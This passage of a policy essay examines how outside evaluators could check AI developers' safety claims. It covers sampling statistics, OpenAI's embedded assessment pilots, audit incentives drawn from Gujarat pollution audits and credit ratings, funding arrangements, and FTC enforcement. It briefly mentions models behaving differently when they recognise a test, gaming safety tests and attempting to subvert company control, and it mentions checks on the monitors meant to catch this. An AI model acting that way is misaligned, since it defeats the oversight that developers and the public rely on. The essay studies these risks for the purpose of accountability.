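The arithmetic works only if the trials are independent and resemble what customers do. Suppose the evaluator writes 100 scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, those 3,000 trials provide little more information than 100 would. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

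A test that omits an unusual kind of use can be even more misleading. If 1% of customers' tasks involve an agent reading untrusted web pages, and the agent fails severely in one in five of them, those tasks alone put the overall rate at 1 in 500, twice the limit. A random sample of 3,000 real tasks would contain about 30 of them and about six severe failures, while a test built from ordinary office tasks might produce none. The best sample therefore comes from real traffic, with customers' private data protected.

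But even a perfect random sample wouldn't show a bank how well the model holds up against an attacker, who looks for the rare request that works and then repeats it. Measuring that requires a separate test. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that found this. That is another reason to examine records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

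Testing this way soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials with no failures, and no evaluator can read that many transcripts. For the worst accidents, evaluators have to rely mostly on evidence about how the developer prevents them.

### Safeguards, decisions and staff

A low failure rate may depend on a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. If the model alone fails in 1 of every 100 uses and the filter stops 90% of those failures, the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the filter is off for 5% of uses, the rate rises to about 1 in 690. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters, so an evaluator should check where a safeguard was running as well as how well it works.

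An outside evaluator would also need records of internal decisions. Messages between testers and managers can show whether someone narrowed the definition of "severe" after a bad result, or whether a team asked for more time before the launch. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants outside assessors to ask whether its staff followed the conditions of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company adequately manages the risks of some activity. Assessors can't answer that without records of what staff did.

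An outside evaluator also needs to talk to the developer's employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "tell you what you're missing." Staff may not volunteer this information to outsiders, a concern that also arose in Meta's 2020 election project. The evaluator should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present.

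Finally, the evaluator publishes its findings, claiming no more than the evidence supports. It might report that it found no severe failures in 3,000 tasks drawn at random from one month's traffic, conclude that the true rate that month was probably below 1 in 1,000, and note that the sample left out customers whose records the company doesn't keep. OpenAI's September principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, but a fix changes the product. The report should still give the original failure rate, and the evaluator would have to test the new version before saying the claim holds for it.

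### What different kinds of access allow

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that evaluators need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send questions to a model and read its answers. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the model's internal computations or retrain it to see whether its good behaviour is superficial. "Grey-box" access allows some of this. The researchers also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as the training data, code, documents and results of the company's own tests.

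An outside checker with black-box access can run 3,000 trials but can't find abandoned tests or draw a sample from real traffic. Records of the developer's tests and the model's traffic are therefore more useful than the model's internal workings for checking the claim about 1 in 1,000 uses. White-box access would help more with a claim about how the model would behave in situations that nobody has tested.

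Brundage and colleagues instead grade whole audits, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in how much of the company an auditor examines, how long the audit lasts, and how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. The last column of the table applies these levels to the claim about severe failures.

| Level | Kind of audit | What the evaluator could conclude |
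|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, with some non-public information | The tested version met the limit, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Wider access that takes in the company's practices, with less reliance on its statements | The claim also agrees with records and interviews that the evaluator checked for itself |
| AAL-3 | A deeper, longer audit with more protection against deception | The claim held throughout the audit, and the company is unlikely to have hidden anything important |
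| AAL-4 | Continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception | The claim still holds, even if the company was willing to cheat |

The first level is roughly the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced models, and they want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. The fourth is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between countries that don't trust each other. A customer buying office software hardly needs that much assurance, but a regulator deciding whether a dangerous model can be released might want more than the first level, which would not catch a company that kept a second set of results.

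### OpenAI's embedded pilots

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The first assessors were Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

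Apollo's staff can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They can publish what they learn from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

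The terms for Transluce are the most detailed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, starting in early December, when its staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' written reasoning, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

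OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs to know who is entering its offices, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a critic. Transluce will not be paid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run and access. The second would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement on it.

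Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its analysis of the models' inner workings to improve the models' safety, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is the weakest of the four as a check on what OpenAI tells the public.

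Transluce also has the clearest procedure for disputes. It takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and will give it the unredacted report. Under the terms Transluce describes, the committee can't order publication, but its members will know what the public version leaves out.

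OpenAI's protocol also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How much a cooling-off period helps depends on its length and whether it also binds the company's recruiters.

These terms improve on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication for written approval and keep the contract's terms confidential. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to participating developers' most capable internal models, but the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. Under the new pilots, Apollo and Transluce can describe the restrictions on their work, so readers are less likely to mistake silence about a subject for reassurance.

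### Promise and practice

Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee investigating a failure would normally start by searching those messages and asking whoever was on duty.

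OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors could have that access and still have much less than an employee does.

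The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators, published six days after Altman's promise, provides a more exact standard. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, by Transluce's count.

| Subject | The Forum's letter | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior employees doing comparable work | Selected models, tests and records |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant people | Apollo can speak freely only to approved employees |
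| Redactions | For a limited time, to protect critical interests such as privacy and security | Transluce's terms cover intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Internal models | No special exception | Transluce cannot publish results about them |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can contact the safety committee directly |
| Number of evaluators | Several, free to say where they disagree | Four, with different subjects |

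OpenAI does best on the last two rows. The most serious gap is that the public will not learn what Transluce found in any model that OpenAI uses for its own research and never releases. Those may be the models that matter most, since the Hugging Face incident happened inside the company. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep unreleased technology secret, but it could let an evaluator publish a failure rate without describing how the model works.

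Employee-level access also has drawbacks. Slack contains personal conversations and customers' information, and every extra person with access to a model gives thieves another way in. The Forum's letter allows exceptions for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. A developer could, for example, begin with the messages of the teams that built and tested the model rather than open the whole company's archive.

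Anthropic's pledge deserves the same scrutiny. METR's autumn study at Anthropic, which began a month before the pledge, had heavy redactions and no direct access to unreleased models. An assessment on those terms would not fulfill the pledge.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots because the company ran them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise, which suggests to him that the company may be retreating from that promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a useful test, although they have not settled the details.

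### The three dismissed researchers

Six weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

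The accounts of why the three lost their jobs conflict. OpenAI said at first that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied telling the news site The Information about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

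OpenAI, however, described to Fortune a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not connect the dismissals to METR. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term corporate interests. The joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

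Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of the people involved. But if employees think, rightly or wrongly, that a colleague lost his job for talking to an evaluator, they are likely to answer its questions as briefly as they can, and the evaluator may never find out what they left out.

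The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. METR is one of the four assessors, so the first fear has not come true. The second is harder to judge because OpenAI's access terms are narrower than Altman promised, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

The pilots' list of approved employees could protect staff, because anyone on it can show that the company authorised the conversation. But it also lets OpenAI choose who speaks to the evaluator. A better arrangement would be a written rule, agreed with the evaluator before work begins, on what any employee may discuss and what needs permission. Staff would then know what they could say, and a developer that punished someone for breaking the rule would have to say which part they broke.

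### Are developers' claims precise enough to check?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, has a more basic objection to plans for verifying safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of their models is "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She also thinks no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions.

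Even if a developer gave an evaluator every record it has, the evaluator might not be able to say whether the model is safe. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it was trained to do well on such tests. No one can be confident about the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly get much better at improving themselves.

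Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time judging companies' arguments and more time producing evidence, as scientists do. She wants them to form their own hypotheses, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy what worked, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done well. She offers METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as an imperfect example, since it described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

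Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This puts pressure on developers to make definite claims. If evaluators investigate only what interests them, a developer can keep making vague claims that nobody has tested.

The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI show how far each side is right. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear example in the logs would disprove it, and an evaluator with all the logs could search seriously for one. Another is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. That depends partly on how future models would reason if they had something to hide, and Cotra thinks the science can't yet answer that kind of question.

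OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes part of her point, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Cotra's objection does not apply to most of the steps in checking a claim about severe failures. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out which version of a model customers are using, whether a filter was running or how many tests the company left unpublished. The same is true of counting deleted files in 3,000 tasks, or asking staff who decided to launch and what those people knew. These questions are about things that have already happened, so an evaluator can answer them with good records and honest witnesses.

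The objection is strongest against the last step, inferring from those facts that the overall risk is low. The rule of three assumes that future uses will resemble the sample, so it doesn't help with a model that behaves well until it gets an opportunity it has never had. When a company claims that overall risk is low, an evaluator can report what it looked for and found, and say that the company's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Publishing the evidence matters more in such cases because other scientists may read it differently. A redaction that would barely affect a count of failures could leave them only the evaluator's opinion to examine.

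## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Even a skilled evaluator with full access has a reason to be lenient if the company it is checking can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how much this matters is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

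### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

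The researchers checked the auditors' readings by having engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

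The reform covered a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. The colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700, and the most accurate half received $1,050.

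False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants' pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports the reduction in pollution as 28%. Most of that reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

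Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reform. The old system's problem therefore went beyond a few dishonest firms. The same firms reported differently under different incentives, which is a reason not to rely only on an AI evaluator's good character.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused its effects, because every plant under the reform got all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the parts depended on one another. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

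Gujarat changed its audit rules statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

### How AI differs

More than 30 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, and more firms wanted work under the reform than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. If three were qualified for a job, random assignment would hardly stop a developer from seeking favour with all three.

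Occasional repeat checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest evaluator that does few evaluations. An auditor who files false reports on 15 plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a repeat check, would avoid every check only 3.5% of the time (0.8^15). An AI evaluator that did two assessments a year would avoid any check that year 64% of the time (0.8^2), so someone would have to recheck most of its work rather than a fifth.

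The bigger difference is that the colleges and the auditors measured with the same standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings pointed to a false report. Two honest AI evaluators can reach very different answers. Even within a single team, METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to copy its methods. Paying for accuracy would suit only questions with a definite answer, such as whether a safety filter was running on a given day.

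Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of those in the sample. An honest report on an AI model will change little if nobody can act on it.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for AI evaluators in some ways. There are few of them, and they judge the risk of a default that may be years away. The company or bank that sells the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recounts how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those ratings and lost heavily when the housing market fell.

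Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. One compared two teams within a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the agency's business, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit what happened in Gujarat.

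In 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law instead required a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board, so issuers still choose their rating agencies.

### Seven arrangements

People have proposed at least seven ways to organise AI evaluation. The table gives the usual form of each, although details vary between proposals.

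| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who gets the full report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer decides |
| Philanthropy pays | Evaluator volunteers; developer grants access | Donors | Donors or developer | Evaluator and developer | Publicity, if the developer allows it |
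| Common fund | Fund's administrator | All developers, by formula | Administrator | Developer and an oversight body | Developer must respond; a regulator or court may act |
| Licensed verifiers compete | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; government can revoke the licence | Developer, and government if the law requires | Developer may lose its certificate |
| Regulator assigns | Regulator | Developer | Regulator | Regulator and developer | Regulator can act |
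| Insurers assess | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Either side, by ending the policy | Insurer | Higher premium or no cover |
| Government staff evaluate | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government | Government can act, if it has the power |

### Evaluators the developer hires

Illinois has enacted the first American law that requires outside audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Independent auditors must review the developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026), *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, which reported on the bill before Pritzker signed it. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that the audits start in 2028 and that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent"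 of the companies. The law names no authority to approve or assign auditors, so developers will probably choose their own. The requirement of financial independence could help a great deal or very little, depending on whether it covers an auditor's interest in being hired again the next year.

Defenders of letting developers choose and pay their evaluators can point out that companies already do this with the firms that audit their accounts. A developer can also find the right specialists quickly, and an evaluator with a reputation for honesty is worth more to it. Miles Brundage, who runs a non-profit that promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models. Buyers would then have a reason to prefer strict auditors.

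That depends on buyers being able to tell a strict audit from a lenient one. In Gujarat, the buyers were the plants being audited, and they preferred lenient audits. Gujarat's old system also had certificates, limits on repeat work and penalties for cheating, much like the safeguards now proposed for AI. These did not prevent false reports. Accounting also has a public body that inspects auditors, and Illinois would need an equivalent for the comparison with accounting to be strong.

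### Grants and common funds

An evaluator funded by grants has no fee to lose and can publish unwelcome findings, as METR did about Anthropic's warning threshold. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that grants let evaluators try experimental methods and repeat one another's work, but bring weaker quality control and less public accountability. The developer still controls the evaluator's access, and donors may own shares in the developer. Donors can also lose interest, and nobody has to keep paying, so grants suit research and criticism better than a legally required yearly audit.

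In a common fund, developers pay but an administrator chooses the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies.

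The proposed fund would rely on voluntary contributions, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body. A company that disliked the results could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has the same weakness. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust for the board, so it does not pay the members directly, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

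*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory fund instead. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan of what they would test and how. A committee would choose among the qualified bids, and the developer could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator could block.

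A compulsory fund stops any one developer from rewarding leniency, but developers could still try to influence it together. Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. To limit such influence, the proposal would keep companies and evaluators out of the fund's management and have a public body approve its budget. That would help, although the industry could still lobby the public body. An administrator that controlled all the work could also favour evaluators who shared its views, which is a reason to publish the bids and explain how the winners were chosen.

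Of the seven arrangements, such a fund is the closest to the Gujarat reform, which also used a central pool. But none of the eight American laws and bills that the paper reviews appears to include one, and legislators have so far preferred to let developers hire the evaluator.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises how these markets would work. The government would set safety outcomes and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check developers against them. Developers would have to buy oversight from an IVO, and IVOs would compete for their business. The IVOs would write the technical rules, since they can understand new models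 faster than legislators and update their methods without waiting for a new law.

AI Frontiers argues that this approach is flawed because the developer usually selects and pays the verifier. Verifiers could then compete to be lenient, as rating agencies did. To counter this, the government in Hadfield's design would hold verifiers accountable for outcomes and could revoke the licence of any verifier whose clients caused too much harm.

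That reply works for common harms. If one verifier's clients deleted customers' files three times as often as another's, a regulator could see the difference within months. It works badly for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier and a strict one would have the same clean record until a disaster happened. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes these organisations, partly concedes this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It wants compulsory checks for catastrophic risks and voluntary ones for harm to people and property, and accepts that a competitive market fits the voluntary checks "more naturally".

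California has enacted a voluntary version, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but can't make its fee depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bias, but a verifier may still hope that a favorable report will bring more work.

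As the bill changed, certification offered developers less legal protection. An early version would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Weaker protection gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire one at all.

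A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed them. In its letter on SB 813, the group complained that verifiers need not show any minimum experience, hold a recognised accreditation or have independently tested methods. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits in case they were sued. The group represents companies that might have to pay for audits, but its complaint about qualifications is sound, since a state designation could make a weak verifier look reliable.

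Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies can use the verifiers' findings as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months.

### A regulator assigns, and the developer pays

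British financial regulation already includes something close to this. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent expert, called a "skilled person", to review a firm. *Key Institutional Considerations* explains that either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and that the firm pays in both cases. When the regulator appoints the expert, the firm can't choose a lenient reviewer or dismiss one who finds a problem.

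The regulator would have to know enough to pick a good evaluator. It might send a generalist to study a biological risk, or favour a contractor with political connections. A developer would also have to open its most sensitive systems to people it did not choose, and a leak could be dangerous as well as expensive. Supporters can answer that developers could object to an evaluator on specific grounds, such as poor security, and that officials need not have much discretion. In Gujarat, software made the choice instead of officials or plants. But there are so few qualified AI evaluators that somebody would often have to choose by expertise, and they should publish their reasons.

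No American state has enacted this arrangement for AI. The EU AI Office's power to appoint independent experts comes close, but developers still choose the evaluators for most of their routine outside testing.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured losses. An insurer that believed an optimistic report and charged for a 0.1% chance would collect about $1 million a year but pay out an average of $10 million. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to want an accurate assessment, while an evaluator paid a flat fee may not. This is why AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to verifiers that developers choose.

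LawAI, a legal research institute, also argues that an insurer covering several AI developers could pay for safety research that all of them would use but none would fund alone. It compares this to a company that insures most of the households in a neighbourhood, which may find it worthwhile to pay for a safety measure that protects the whole area even if the measure isn't worth the cost to any one household.

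Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but advanced AI has almost no record of large ones. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, one would occur about every 20 years, far too rarely for insurers to learn from. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without a way to verify customers' security. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* favours insurance but says that good risk models for the most advanced AI are missing.

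Supporters reply that a law could force the market to develop. Nuclear plants must carry liability cover although accidents are rare, and insurers price that cover from engineering studies as well as past claims. A specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers could do the same for AI, though it would again be judging its own owners. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

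The insurer or investor can lose only what it has promised to pay. If a catastrophe could cost $1 trillion and the policy covers $1 billion, the insurer has little reason to care about the other 99.9% of the loss. Insurance also covers only harms for which the developer is legally liable. The public may never see the insurer's assessment.

No state has made insurance the main check on AI developers, although Utah required malpractice cover for Doctronic's prescription service. Medical services are a better place to start requiring insurance, because ordinary medical errors are frequent enough to price. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the draft federal Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would have weakened the financial pressure on them.

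### Government staff

Government evaluators need no fee from developers and can use classified information about weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues caution that government evaluation is expensive and that outside evaluators might not develop if the state does all the work. They still think publicly accountable officials should have a larger role where preventing a disaster matters most and private evaluators have other incentives.

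Political pressure is harder to deal with than cost. A government that wants AI companies to invest may prefer mild findings. It may also want harsh ones, for example about a company it is fighting in court, as the US government was fighting Anthropic in 2026. Ministers or agency heads can cut a budget, replace a director or keep a report secret. Supporters of government testing can cite the critical findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the institute can publish them only while ministers tolerate it. A law that gave the director a fixed term and set a publication deadline would offer more protection.

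Federal testing in the United States is still voluntary. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards making it compulsory.

A government can make private evaluations more honest without doing them all itself. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were not allowed to audit those plants commercially, so they had no business there to protect. Government staff could do the same in AI by repeating part of each private evaluation, without telling the evaluator in advance which part. This would need far fewer people than testing every model in full, and a developer would have to influence two separately funded organisations to hide a bad result.

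## What can be done about a false or unsupported safety claim?

Most of the U.S. laws that can apply to a developer's false safety claim are older than AI. They let officials, investors and sometimes competitors go to court over misleading statements about a product or a company. California has added a law specifically about catastrophic risk.

### Evidence before the claim

Since the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, has required companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An objective claim is one that evidence could confirm or refute, such as "blocks 99% of attacks", as opposed to "an assistant you can trust". A company that advertises a figure without evidence breaks the rule even if later tests confirm the figure.

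A company that says "tests show" must have those tests. For other claims, the FTC decides how much evidence a company needs by considering what experts in the field would expect, how much the evidence would cost and how much harm a false claim could do. A safety claim therefore usually needs more support than a claim about speed.

This rule suits AI because officials only have to show that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, not measure the model's true failure rate. Suppose a developer advertises fewer than 1 severe failure in 1,000 uses after 200 clean trials. By the rule of three, those trials show only that the rate is probably below 15 in 1,000, so the claim is unsupported whatever the true rate is.

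The rule applies most clearly to advertising and sales material, while research papers have more protection. In 2013, a federal appeals court dismissed a drug maker's false-advertising suit over a scientific article that its rival had sponsored. The court treated the article's conclusions on a disputed question as closer to opinion than fact. The rival could also promote the article as long as it described the conclusions accurately. The FTC was not a party to that case, but a developer could make a similar argument to defend its safety papers.

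### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through AI scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024, the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. More than 800 schools had the scanners. In October 2022, one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

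Evolv promised both safety and convenience, but the setting that improved one made the other worse. An AI developer could mislead buyers in the same way by advertising how many dangerous requests a filter blocks but not how many legitimate ones it refuses.

Evolv could also show customers a favourable public report from a centre for sports security at the University of Southern Mississippi, which had tested the scanner in 2021. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, a result included in a private version of the report but left out of the public one. The sample is small, but it is enough to refute the "all weapons" claim. The finding came out because IPVM, a security research firm, made a freedom of information request, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. IPVM also reported that Evolv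 had helped to edit the public version. Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and AI developers argue much the same when they redact an evaluator's report.

Evolv had also said that the British government had tested and approved its technology, which the BBC found was untrue. The company had influenced what the public learned from one test and misdescribed the other, but a buyer who saw a university report and a government's name would have thought the product had been independently checked.

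Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, the BBC reported. It had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, and the settlement order bars it from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or "testing, or the results of any testing". It paid no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under its general powers, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order.

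### Accuracy figures

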